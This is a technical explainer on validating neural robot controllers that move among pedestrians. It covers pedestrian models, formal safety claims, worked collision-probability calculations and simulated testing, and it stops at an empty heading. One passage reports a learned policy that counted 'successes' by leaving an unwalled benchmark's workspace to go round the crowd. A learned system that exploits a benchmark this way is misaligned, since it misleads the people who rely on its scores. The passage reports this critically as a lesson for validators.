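# Safety validation of neural network controllers for robots among pedestrians

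## The controller, the pedestrians and what validation has to show

A neural motion controller is a neural network that steers a robot. A growing number of the delivery robots and powered wheelchairs that share pavements with people use one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines safety validation as investigating whether a system keeps to a safety property in its operating domain. The operating domain is the set of places, speeds, crowd densities and conditions for which someone claims safety. For these robots, the property is nearly always that robot and pedestrian do not touch, and a failure is any event that the property forbids. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, and lists among the reasons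 unpredictable surroundings and components whose workings cannot be usefully inspected.

### From observation to command

A neural network controller is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in an observation and returns a command several times a second. *SNAP* (Wolfram, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on the four-legged robot ANYmal. Ten times a second, the network receives the direction of the goal, the robot's velocity, the previous command, and a map of terrain types and nearby obstacles in the 5 by 5 m area around the robot. It returns a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. A second network converts these into leg movements, and a laser-based detector places the pedestrians on the map. A fault in any of these parts can lead to a collision, so the system under test is the controller together with whatever sensing, tracking and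 vehicle dynamics the test includes.

Other designs use different inputs and outputs. The controller in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes camera images and satellite positioning data and returns a series of waypoints. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026), the network plans five velocity commands at intervals of 0.25 s; the robot carries out the first, discards the rest and plans again. In all of these designs, the command changes the scene and the changed scene supplies the next observation, a cycle called the closed loop.

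Engineers set the weights by training. In reinforcement learning, the network drives a simulated robot, a formula scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring commands more likely. Wolfram and colleagues' formula adds points for progress towards the goal and deducts them for collisions, closeness to pedestrians, bad terrain and jerky motion. A collision therefore lowers the score, but other terms can offset it, and nothing in the procedure rules one out. With 13 simulated pedestrians, their robot succeeded in 84.4% of 500 episodes when the pedestrians walked at 0.5 m/s and 45.2% when they walked at 1.3 m/s. These figures don't give collision rates, because the failures include episodes that ran out of time or ended on forbidden ground. Wolfram and colleagues attribute the drop to the small map, where a fast pedestrian reaches the robot almost immediately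 after entering.

Imitation learning instead adjusts the network's weights until its commands match those that a human driver or another program gave in the same situation. He and colleagues used recordings of remotely driven robots, and they describe two weaknesses of such data. Small errors carry the robot into situations that the recordings lack, where its errors grow. The recordings also consist mostly of straight driving on clear pavement, with few of the dangerous moments that matter most. They therefore synthesised examples of the robot drifting off course, each with a matching recovery, and trained on those too.

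Li and Garcke used both kinds of training. Their network first imitated about 3,000 simulated episodes driven by ORCA, a hand-written collision-avoidance rule, and then trained for some 12 million steps with reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 90.6% of episodes on a standard benchmark. But in 19.8% of those successes the robot had left the workspace, which let it go round the crowd instead of through it. A validator who read only the success rates would have missed this. ORCA, which involves no learning, left the workspace in 31.8% of its successes, so the problem was in the benchmark, which had no walls.

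### Why reading the weights is not enough

The owner of a trained network can read every weight, but the network is still hard to interpret. Each command comes from thousands or millions of multiplications and additions, with nonlinear steps in between, and a single weight seldom means anything alone. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) name this lack of interpretability as a known weakness of learned robot controllers, along with poor behaviour in conditions unlike the training data.

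Large language models can now read some small networks. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights of a 4,547-weight controller that never got a toy car up its hill, and one round of edits raised its success rate from 0% to 100%. A similar edit raised a hovering moon lander's success rate from 0% to 85.6%. But every repaired controller implemented a known textbook solution, and when Kundu asked which task a network had been trained for, the model often just named the familiar benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same model on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. It did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation from input to output. It misidentified a network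 that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy as one that recognises animals. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a specially trained language model simulated a tiny network from its weights, but only when the calculation was split into explicit steps.

These abilities are real and growing, but they don't yet let a validator predict what the controller will do in a situation nobody has tried. Kundu established that the repairs worked by running each controller for 1,024 episodes. However, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) points out that someone watching a robot run sees what went wrong but not why. Software can also prove limited statements about a network's outputs by calculating with its weights instead of interpreting them, though Corso and colleagues considered this feasible only for small networks. Even a perfect account of the network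 would describe only half of the closed loop, because the other half is the people around the robot.

### What pedestrians add

Pedestrians change how they move in response to a robot. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked beside commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, for a week in each. Pedestrians consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside for anyone. In the busier district, people walked fast with their eyes ahead or on their phones, and there were near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps around the knee-high robots. Cheon and Shin present their findings as partial, but *Walking with Robots* (2026) also reports that earlier studies repeatedly observed bystanders clearing space for robots and adapting to their movement. A robot may therefore avoid collisions on the street as much because of the pedestrians' behavior as because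 of its controller. For the same reason, recordings of people around one robot are weak evidence of how they would move around another.

In any simulated test, researchers have to settle this question when they choose the pedestrian model, which is the rule, probability distribution or set of bounds for how people may move. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the simulated people cannot perceive the robot during training, so it has to do all the avoiding, but they can perceive it during testing. Li and Garcke's pedestrians ignore the robot throughout. Wolfram and colleagues use pedestrians who slow down for the robot with a set probability. Scores from these simulators are not comparable, because a robot's success rate among people who step aside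 is weak evidence of how it would perform among people who do not.

Collisions usually result from a series of small movements and responses, each harmless by itself, and rarely from a single bad observation. Corso and colleagues note that the search for failures is therefore a search over whole trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with length. If one pedestrian in an empty street could make only five different movements at each step, there would be 625 possible walks of four steps and about 95 trillion of twenty steps.

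Validation also has to deal with rare failures. The research controllers above fail so often that a few dozen trials would expose them. A product ready for the street should fail very rarely, so ordinary testing would produce almost only successes. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite targets of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. They call the problem the curse of rarity, meaning that most of the available data carries little information about the events that matter.

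### Finding, estimating and proving

Let x be everything the surroundings do in one encounter, step by step. Corso and colleagues call this a disturbance trajectory. For a fixed robot and simulator, x determines whether the encounter ends in contact. A validator can ask three questions about x.

- Finding a failure, or falsification, means producing one x that ends in contact. A common refinement, adaptive stress testing among its methods, looks for the most probable such x.
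- Estimating how often failures occur means computing P_fail, the probability that an x drawn from the pedestrian model ends in contact.
- Proving safety means showing that no x in a stated set ends in contact, typically by enclosing every position the robot and pedestrian could reach.

One failure is enough to refute a claim that the robot never hits anyone, but it does not show how often collisions would happen. A search that finds no failure does not prove the claim either, since the next trajectory might have failed. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes the same point about ships. An estimate does give a frequency, but that frequency is for the pedestrian model and applies to the street only as far as the model resembles the people there. A proof covers every trajectory in its set, including those nobody thought of, but it does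 not cover pedestrians who violate its assumptions. Corso and colleagues treat proof separately from validation and call it formal verification. The textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, *Algorithms for Validation*, treats search, estimation and proof in one framework, which suits robots better because the answers complement each other.

He, Fan and colleagues want to combine proof with estimation by proving that P_fail lies below a chosen threshold. They argue that proof for every scenario is infeasible for complex robots in complex places, and that estimates from simulation can understate the risk because the simulated robot and surroundings differ from the real ones. The hard part of their proposal is the probability distribution, which for pedestrians depends on how the robot behaves. For people who respond to the robot, they suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonable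 given the law and knowledge of the setting. This assumption is less realistic but gives a safer bound.

The coverage of every such answer is the part of the operating domain, and of possible pedestrian behaviour, to which it applies. Wolfram and colleagues' speed trials cover walkers at 0.5 to 1.3 m/s who follow one model of crowd motion, but not runners. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to measure coverage and so decide when to stop testing. A validator can stop when the estimated failure probability is below a threshold with high confidence. Where no probabilities are available, the validator can measure how well the tested trajectories fill the space of possible ones, for example by the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. For long encounters that space becomes too big, and the validator may count the situations visited instead. But many conceivable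 situations can never arise, so coverage measured this way stays low however long the tests run.

### One encounter with a known answer

We can compare the methods on an encounter simple enough to solve exactly. A robot and a pedestrian approach each other on parallel lines, and the robot's controller fails to react.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Robot | disc of radius 0.35 m, starts at (0, 0), moves along x at 1.5 m/s |
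| Pedestrian | disc of radius 0.25 m, starts at (6.0, 1.5), walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s |
| Duration | four steps of 0.5 s |
| Disturbance | in each step, an independent sideways acceleration towards the robot's line, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 m/s² |
| Failure | contact at t = 2 s, the only moment at which the test checks |

A controller might plausibly hold its speed here, because a map that reaches 2.5 m ahead, like the one Wolfram and colleagues use, would show this pedestrian only about 0.8 s before the check.

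At t = 2 s the robot has reached x = 3.0 m and the pedestrian x = 3.2 m, so their centres are 0.2 m apart along x. The radii add up to 0.60 m, so the discs touch if the sideways distance between the centres is at most √(0.60² − 0.20²) = 0.566 m. This distance began at 1.5 m, so contact needs a sideways shift of at least 0.934 m.

An acceleration a₁ in the first step moves the pedestrian 0.125a₁ during that step and leaves a sideways speed of 0.5a₁, which adds 0.75a₁ over the remaining 1.5 s. Later accelerations have less time to act. The total shift is

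0.875a₁ + 0.625a₂ + 0.375a₃ + 0.125a₄.

A weighted sum of independent normal draws is also normal. Its standard deviation here is 0.2 × √(0.875² + 0.625² + 0.375² + 0.125²) = 0.229 m. Contact therefore requires a sum 4.08 standard deviations from the mean, so the failure probability is about 2.3 in 100,000, or one encounter in 44,000. The first draw alone would cause contact only if it exceeded 1.07 m/s², which is more than five standard deviations, so in practice contact requires several draws in the same direction.

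This probability depends on how failure is defined. The robot and pedestrian draw level about 0.07 s after the check at 2 s. Checking when they are level would give a probability roughly four times as high, if the pedestrian kept the same sideways speed. The check stays at 2 s to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

The formula exists only because neither the robot nor the pedestrian reacts to the other. Once the controller responds to the pedestrian, the robot's position at 2 s depends on all four draws through the whole network. If the pedestrian also responds to the robot, the pedestrian's path no longer depends on the draws alone. Real systems have no such formula for their failure probability, so validators sample encounters, search them for failures, or enclose them in bounds.

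## Stating the safety claim and choosing a pedestrian model

The claim that a robot is safe around people is too vague to test. A testable version is that, in operating domain D, among pedestrians who move according to model M, the forbidden event F happens within time T with probability at most p. Changing any one of these terms can affect whether the claim is true.

The encounter worked out above fixes D, M, F and T but not p. Its failure probability was 2.3 in 100,000, so the controller passes if we tolerate one contact in 10,000 encounters and fails if we tolerate one in 100,000. This controller does not respond to the pedestrian, so a pass mostly reflects how mild the encounter is.

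A tolerance per encounter also needs a figure for how many encounters occur in the domain. A robot that met 200 people a day in this way would touch someone about every 220 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would touch someone four or five times a day.

### Choosing the forbidden event

No robot can guarantee the simplest safety claim, that it never touches anyone, among people who may do anything, since a person can walk into a parked robot. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) distinguish several weaker claims and prove them for a family of hand-written controllers. For moving obstacles, passive safety assumes only that the obstacles' top speed V is known, while passive friendly safety also assumes that their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time are known.

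| Claim | What the robot must do | What the claim hides |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | keep a positive distance to obstacles that never move | every collision with a pedestrian |
| Passive safety | keep a positive distance whenever its own speed is above zero | contact with a robot that has stopped in someone's path |
| Passive friendly safety | in addition, leave people room to stop once it has stopped | contact with people who react more slowly or brake less hard than assumed |
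| Passive orientation safety | as passive safety, for the area its sensors cover | contact with people who arrive from outside that area |

Suppose the controller in our encounter brakes at 1.5 m/s² from t = 1 s. The robot stops at t = 2 s, at x = 2.25 m. A pedestrian who has drifted onto the robot's line is then 0.95 m away, which leaves 0.35 m between the two discs. Walking at 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian hits the robot 0.25 s later. This satisfies passive safety because the robot is standing still, but it violates passive friendly safety, which requires a gap of more than V²/(2b) + τV, where V is the pedestrian's speed, b the pedestrian's braking and τ the reaction time. With b = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the gap would have to exceed 1.19 m.

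Passive safety is demanding enough while the robot moves. Before a robot travelling at speed v may choose to accelerate, Mitsch and colleagues require the gap to exceed

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where b is now the robot's braking, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the robot's stopping distance and the second is how far a pedestrian can walk in the meantime. The rest covers the delay before the robot can react. If our robot only holds its speed (A = 0), brakes at 1.5 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s, the sum is 0.75 + 1.40 + 0.29 = 2.44 m. More than half of that is the pedestrian's share. A map that reaches 2.5 m from the robot's centre reaches only 2.15 m from its edge, so the robot would have to slow to about 1.35 m/s before it could make the promise.

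Some validators prefer to forbid only contact that the robot could have avoided. This seems fair, but whether contact was avoidable depends on how far back they look. A robot that comes round a blind corner too fast can no longer avoid a person on the other side, though it could have a second earlier. The same problem arises in searches for failures, such as adaptive stress testing, because they also need a rule for assigning blame.

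Lost clearance means coming closer than a set distance. It happens far more often than contact, so measuring it takes fewer trials, but the two measures can rank controllers in opposite orders. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controller in which neural networks set how far ahead a conventional planner plans. When half the crowd reacted to the robot, the new controller collided in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 5.6% for the best earlier learned controller. But it spent 20.4% of its time inside the safety distance, compared with 11.5% for the earlier one.

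A parked robot satisfies nearly all of these claims, so they favor robots that freeze unless they are paired with a claim about reaching the goal. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, a classic planner called the dynamic window approach never hit a person in the main test, but ran out of time in 32.1% of episodes. Mitsch and colleagues address this problem by also proving that, under stated conditions, their robot can still reach its goal.

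### Replayed recordings

A validator can avoid inventing pedestrian behaviour by replaying recordings of real pedestrians. The benchmark *SocNavBench* (2021) does this in 33 episodes with 44 pedestrians on average, all of whom follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. *SocNavBench* argues that a reactive model would bring in its designer's assumptions about speed, acceleration and comfortable distance. In a dense stream of people, a robot that makes others change course is behaving badly anyway. The paper concedes that this reasoning fails in a supermarket aisle or hospital corridor, where a person walking down the middle would normally make room.

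Replaying recorded pedestrian motion usually makes the robot look less safe than it is, because it counts collisions that a real person would have prevented by stepping aside. But it also misses collisions caused by people reacting to the robot, such as when someone dodges to the same side as the robot or stops dead in front of it, because the recording was made without the robot.

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned 44 first-person walking videos from 29 cities into a simulator. For each 20-second clip, software estimated which ground was walkable and where each visible pedestrian went. A simulated robot then moved through the scene while the pedestrians repeated their recorded walks. A neural controller trained in this simulator succeeded in 92.6% of 2,155 unseen episodes and hit a pedestrian in 3.7%.

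The recorded person's own path was also run through the simulator as a reference. It was free of collisions in only 72% of episodes, while 21% ended in contact with a pedestrian and 7% in contact with a static obstacle.

A collision in one of every five clips is unrealistic, because people who film walking tours do not bump into others that often. Missing reactions cannot explain the result, because on this one path the recording already contains everyone's reactions to the walker. The remaining explanation is the reconstruction. The simulator replaces the walker with a robot measuring 0.7 by 0.5 m, represents each pedestrian as a disc, and estimates all positions from a single moving camera. An error of 10 or 20 cm is enough to turn a close pass into a collision. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues do not break the figure down, so we cannot tell how much comes from shape and how much from position.

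The neural controller probably did better than the human because it steered round the same estimated discs that the collision check uses, whereas the walker steered round real people. Its 3.7% collision rate is therefore useful for comparing controllers in this simulator but a poor estimate of what would happen on those streets. Anyone running a replay test should also run the recorded person through it and report the result, since this takes almost no extra work.

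### Random accelerations

The pedestrian in our encounter follows the simplest probabilistic model, drawing a new acceleration at every step. This person does not react to the robot, so the robot again has to do all the avoiding. Whether the validation underestimates or overestimates the robot's safety depends mostly on how the accelerations are drawn.

Increasing the standard deviation of the accelerations from 0.2 to 0.3 m/s² raises the failure probability from one in 44,000 to about one in 300. The assumption that steps are independent matters even more. Someone who decides to cross the pavement keeps accelerating the same way for longer than one half-second step. If the pedestrian instead draws one acceleration a, with the original standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and keeps it for all four steps, the sideways shift is 2a, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. Contact then needs a shift of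 only 2.3 standard deviations, which happens about once in 100 encounters. This change alone raises the failure probability by a factor of more than 400, with the same robot, speeds and typical size of acceleration.

### Social forces

Most crowd simulators make people react. In 1995, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed treating a walker's motives as if they were physical forces:

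dw/dt = (v⁰e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(walls) + Σ f(attractions) + fluctuations.

Here w is the pedestrian's preferred velocity, v the actual velocity, v⁰ the desired speed and e the direction of the goal. The first term pulls the pedestrian back towards the desired velocity, v⁰e, within a relaxation time τ. Actual speed equals preferred speed up to a cap set at 1.3 times the desired speed.

The repulsive force from another person is the negative gradient of the potential 2.1·exp(−b/0.3) m²/s², where b is half the short axis, in metres, of an ellipse that passes through the walker. The ellipse's foci are the other person's current position and their position 2 s later, so the force reaches further ahead of people than to their sides. The model halves the force from anything outside the walker's 200° field of view.

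Helbing and Molnár's simulations used a mean desired speed of 1.34 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s, and a τ of 0.5 s. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) later measured a desired speed of 1.29 ± 0.19 m/s and a τ of 0.54 ± 0.05 s, and found that the first term described people's acceleration well. These results support the model of a person walking alone, but they are not evidence of how people respond to a robot.

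A simulator can let the robot repel pedestrians with the same force as a person would. At t = 1.5 s, our pedestrian has drifted to within 0.6 m of the robot's line and is roughly on course for contact. The formula gives a push of about 0.9 m/s² away from the line, more than four times the standard deviation of the random draws. The simulated person therefore does much of the avoiding, which biases the verdict in the robot's favour.

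The pull towards the desired velocity changes the estimated probability of contact even if the pedestrian ignores the robot completely. If we keep the same random draws and add only this term, with τ = 0.5 s, each sideways movement dies away and the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.079 m instead of 0.229 m. Contact would then require a shift of 11.8 standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10³¹. That figure is not credible, because a modeller who adds the pull would have to make the fluctuations larger to match the same observed walks. Helbing and Molnár left fluctuations out of their simulations altogether. A model like theirs can reproduce how crowds flow without containing any usable information about how often one person swerves.

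### Reciprocal collision avoidance

ORCA, the rule that Li and Garcke's network first imitated, is also a common model of pedestrians. For each neighbour, an agent works out which velocities would lead to contact within the next few seconds. It finds the smallest change in relative velocity that would prevent contact, and makes half of that change on the assumption that the neighbour will make the other half. It then chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one among those that satisfy this condition for every neighbour.

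*SocNavBench* states that ORCA's guarantee against collision holds only if all agents follow the same rule. Pedestrians do not follow it, so a robot that makes half the correction may still collide with a pedestrian who makes none. In its own test with replayed pedestrians, the benchmark assigned the whole correction to the robot, but ORCA still hit pedestrians in 8 of the 33 episodes, typically because it turned away too late.

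Simulating pedestrians with ORCA and letting them see the robot introduces the opposite error. In standard ORCA, the pedestrian knows the robot's exact position and velocity, responds without delay and always does its share of the avoiding. Few people looking at a phone while walking react this well, so the test is again biased in the robot's favour.

### Learned and cognitively based pedestrians

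A network trained on recorded walks can predict each person's next movement from everyone's recent ones, and a simulator can use these predictions to move its pedestrians. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained one such network, Trajectron++, on 82,880 pedestrian tracks from their videos. The simulated pedestrians react to the robot, but in the way people in the videos reacted to a person with a camera. Such models also have few examples of the rare, dangerous situations that matter most, a shortage that Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) identify in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* as the main weakness of data-driven models.

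Their own model instead gives a simulated pedestrian human limits, and its behaviour follows from them. The pedestrian perceives only some of the nearby vehicles, misjudges their distance, and estimates their speed and acceleration from these noisy observations. Every 0.3 s it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and any change of movement begins after an average delay of 0.35 s. Reinforcement learning then finds the behaviour that best balances safety against waiting, effort and progress. The simulated pedestrians hesitate and abandon crossings without being programmed to do so. The model covers people crossing roads in front of cars, so using it for pavement robots would need new evidence.

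An older model of this kind, COMMOTIONS, has already been used in a vehicle test. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) compared it with the standard pedestrian in the driving simulator CARLA, which heads for its destination with only simple avoidance. A car controlled by either CARLA's own controller or the open-source driving software Autoware approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h. The pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away. Each combination had 20 runs, which for COMMOTIONS meant four runs for each of five simulated individuals.

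The car repeatedly hit the standard pedestrian, mostly at 10 to 14 s. It never hit the human-like one, although 20 runs without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate above one in ten. The human-like pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs at 6 s and in nearly all at 18 s, a pattern similar to that of real pedestrians. With CARLA's controller at 6 s, the car braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in over 80% of runs with the standard pedestrian and in under 20% with the human-like one.

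CARLA's controller has an emergency stop but no yielding behaviour, so the human-like pedestrians must have done much of the avoiding. This result therefore does not show that the standard pedestrian was too harsh and the cars were safe.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues next drew 100 simulated individuals and searched for the arrival time that gave each one the smallest time gap between the two parties passing the crossing point. The gap fell below 1.5 s, their threshold for danger, for eight individuals, and even then not every time. They then tuned one setting of CARLA's controller, the distance at which it starts an emergency stop, on three sets of scenarios and tested the results on the 100 worst cases from the search.

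| Controller | Mean gap | Smallest gap | Runs with sudden braking | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on the dangerous human-like cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random human-like cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on a rule-based "jaywalker" | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The jaywalker model dashes out, freezes and turns back in ways people rarely do, and tuning against it produced a car that brakes too early. Tuning on the dangerous human-like cases removed every gap below 1.5 s and made the car much less overcautious. The overlap between the two sets of cases partly guarantees that result, since the eight tuning cases were among the 100 test cases. The study also had only one pedestrian, one car and one adjustable setting, and no neural controller. Still, it gives a good reason to avoid pedestrian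 models that are too hostile as well as those that are too benign, because tuning against an overly hostile model also produces a worse controller.

### Worst-case bounds

A validator who distrusts all these models can instead assume only limits on how a person can move. The limit may be a top speed, as in the proofs of Mitsch and colleagues, or a top acceleration. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses separate limits on forward and sideways acceleration to define what is reasonably foreseeable. Such a model allows every reaction to the robot within the limits, helpful or malicious, so a safety proof must hold even for the malicious ones.

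In our encounter, suppose the pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 1.4 m/s. In 2 s the pedestrian can cover 2.8 m and needs only 2.75 m to touch the robot, so no proof of safety exists. If the pedestrian keeps walking forward and can only accelerate sideways, contact becomes possible once the limit on sideways acceleration reaches 0.47 m/s². For moving robots with real controllers, answering the same question requires computing reachable sets.

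A generous bound on pedestrian motion can leave a robot hardly able to move. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) calculated the speed at which a car may pass parked vehicles if someone could run out from behind them. When it combined a sprinting pedestrian, a very slow reaction and braking on black ice, the permitted speed fell below 0.01 m/s. Tighter bounds let the robot move faster, but the safety claim then covers fewer people, and whoever sets the bound has to defend it with data about how people in that domain move.

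### Whether the simulated people can see the robot

Some researchers hide the robot from the simulated people in training and show it to them in testing. In the end-to-end navigation paper, hiding the robot is meant to teach the controller to take full responsibility for avoiding people, and showing the robot is meant to make testing realistic.

Training a controller among pedestrians who never react to it is sensible, and an experiment by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They trained one controller among replayed pedestrians, who do not react, and another among social-force pedestrians, who make way. They then ran both controllers through the same test episodes with each type of pedestrian. The controller trained among social-force pedestrians hit a pedestrian in 7.6% of episodes when the test pedestrians made way and in 21.1% when they were replayed. For the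 controller trained on replay, the figures were 1.8% and 4.4%. The controller trained among social-force pedestrians may have learned to rely on people making way, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

Tests in which the simulated pedestrians can see the robot are harder to defend as evidence of safety. In the main test of the end-to-end navigation paper, ten controllers had success rates from 63.5% to 95.1%, but none hit a person in more than 1.1% of episodes. In a second, more open setting, none of twelve controllers hit anyone. Even the weak controllers almost never hit anyone, so the collision rate may mainly reflect how well the simulated people get out of the way.

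Shi and colleagues measured the effect by varying how many of 20 simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot. The table gives the share of 250 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Controller | None react | 5 react | 10 react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 72.4% | 56.4% | 45.2% |
| DS-RNN (learned) | 42.4% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| ORCA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 7.2% |
| GST-RL (learned) | 10.0% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
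| Shi and colleagues' controller | 11.6% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

Every controller collides less often as more pedestrians react to the robot, and ORCA's collision rate falls by more than two thirds. The last two controllers also swap ranks, though the difference in the first column is only 25 collisions against 29 and could be chance. Making the robot invisible to pedestrians is a severe test, and sometimes an unfair one, because a crowd that ignores the robot can leave it nowhere to go. A validator can run the same episodes with the robot visible and invisible, and report both collision rates. The difference between them shows how much the safety claim relies on pedestrians to prevent collisions.

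### Changing the population

People also differ in how they react, and a test with one fixed mixture of pedestrians cannot show whether its result depends on that mixture. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) kept the physical encounters fixed and changed only the pedestrians.

The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash read 600 synthetic personas, short records of invented people with fields such as patience, mobility and time pressure. For each persona, it answered questions about eight encounters with a robot, such as whether the person would continue, slow down or yield. A fixed formula converted the answers into seven settings, including a preferred speed of 0.6 to 1.8 m/s, a clearance of 0.3 to 1.2 m and a reaction delay of 0.15 to 1.2 s. ORCA then moved the pedestrians according to these settings.

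Tan and colleagues formed eight populations from the personas. One consisted of identical average pedestrians and another of all 600 personas. Four others consisted of personas with high time pressure, a need for mobility support, high caution and low trust in robots, respectively. The last two contained the same 202 personas, with their original relaxed schedules in one population and a deadline in the other.

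The study tested three robot controllers with eight pedestrian populations. One controller swerved only when a conflict was imminent, one pulled aside early and waited, and one used ORCA. All three use hand-written rules rather than neural networks. The 312 episodes covered pavements, crossings, bottlenecks and obstructions between 1.8 and 4.2 m wide. Running every episode with each combination of population and controller gave 7,488 robot runs. Another 2,496 runs without a robot measured how long each pedestrian took undisturbed, so that the difference could be counted as delay.

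For every physical setting, the researchers compared the controllers in pairs and counted how often changing the pedestrian population reversed which one performed better. Giving the 202 personas a deadline, with everything else the same, reversed 8.6% of the comparisons by robot travel time, 22.4% of those by mean pedestrian delay, and 23.9% of those by the delay of the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. Hurried pedestrians lost less time to the swerving and ORCA robots but more to the robot that pulled aside early. Across all pairs of populations, the rates were similar, at 8.7% for travel time and 25.8% for mean delay. Excluding settings where at least one controller failed to finish lowered these rates only to 5.0% and 21.5%.

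Tan and colleagues also found the contrast between travel time and delay when they used another language model (9.1% and 25.6%) or another model of pedestrian motion, but its size varied. On a smaller set of episodes, the rate of mean-delay reversals was 10.5% with ORCA pedestrians and 35.2% with the alternative.

In one check, they randomly shuffled the complete sets of motion settings among the personas, and the reversal rate for mean delay fell from 28.4% to 19.8%. The shuffled populations should differ largely by chance, so a good part of the reversals may come from which individuals happened to meet the robot rather than from the character of the population.

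The populations are synthetic, and nobody has checked the formula against people whose traits, answers and walking were all recorded. Tan and colleagues say that the deadline result does not estimate how deadlines affect real pedestrians. The reversals are in delay and travel time, not collisions. Across all populations combined, the swerving controller hit pedestrians in 2.6% of runs, the early-yielding one in 5.4% and ORCA in 2.1%, but Tan and colleagues do not report how often that ordering reversed. They also did not test whether a change of population can reverse which of two neural controllers is safer, though the same matched design could be used to test it.

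## Running simulated trials and reading the collision rate

Once validators have a testable claim and a pedestrian model, they can use Monte Carlo testing, which means simulating many random encounters and counting the failures. This method requires no access to the network's weights and works the same way for one pedestrian as for twenty.

### From simulator to count

A test of this kind has six steps.

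1. Choose a simulator that contains the robot's dynamics, its sensors and a pedestrian model.
2. Define scenarios, such as a corridor, a doorway or a crossing, and the number of people in each.
3. Randomise the robot's start and goal and the pedestrians' positions, speeds and goals.
4. Fix the seeds, which are the numbers that start the random number generator, so that anyone can replay an episode and every controller faces the same ones.
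5. Run each episode until the robot reaches its goal, hits something or runs out of time.
6. Count the collisions, the timeouts and the intrusions, which are moments when the robot is closer to a person than a set distance.

Randomising the environment can greatly change the result. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, quote results for MODSRL, an earlier learned controller. With ten pedestrians, it timed out in 1.6% of episodes in a fixed environment and 12.8% in a random one. With 15 pedestrians, the rates were 4.8% and 38.2%.

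Li and Garcke use separate seeds to train the network, choose its best version, and run the final test. A team that instead chose the version with the fewest collisions on the test episodes would be selecting partly for luck.

Training is also random, so results from one trained network are weak evidence about a design. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) therefore reports averages over five training seeds, with 500 test episodes. Malmir and colleagues trained eight more versions of their controller, four of them without one of its inputs. Six of the eight stood still when the room had no pedestrians, though all of them drove normally with one or more. The main tests had five, seven or ten people, so they could not have revealed this problem, and an empty room belongs among the test scenarios.

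The collision rate also depends on which episodes are counted. Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 copies of their simulated room in parallel for 20.8 s, just longer than the 20 s episode limit, and counted only the first episode in each copy. If they had let the copies restart and counted every finished episode, early collisions would have had too much weight, because the episodes left unfinished at the end would mostly have been long ones.

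### A current benchmark and recent scores

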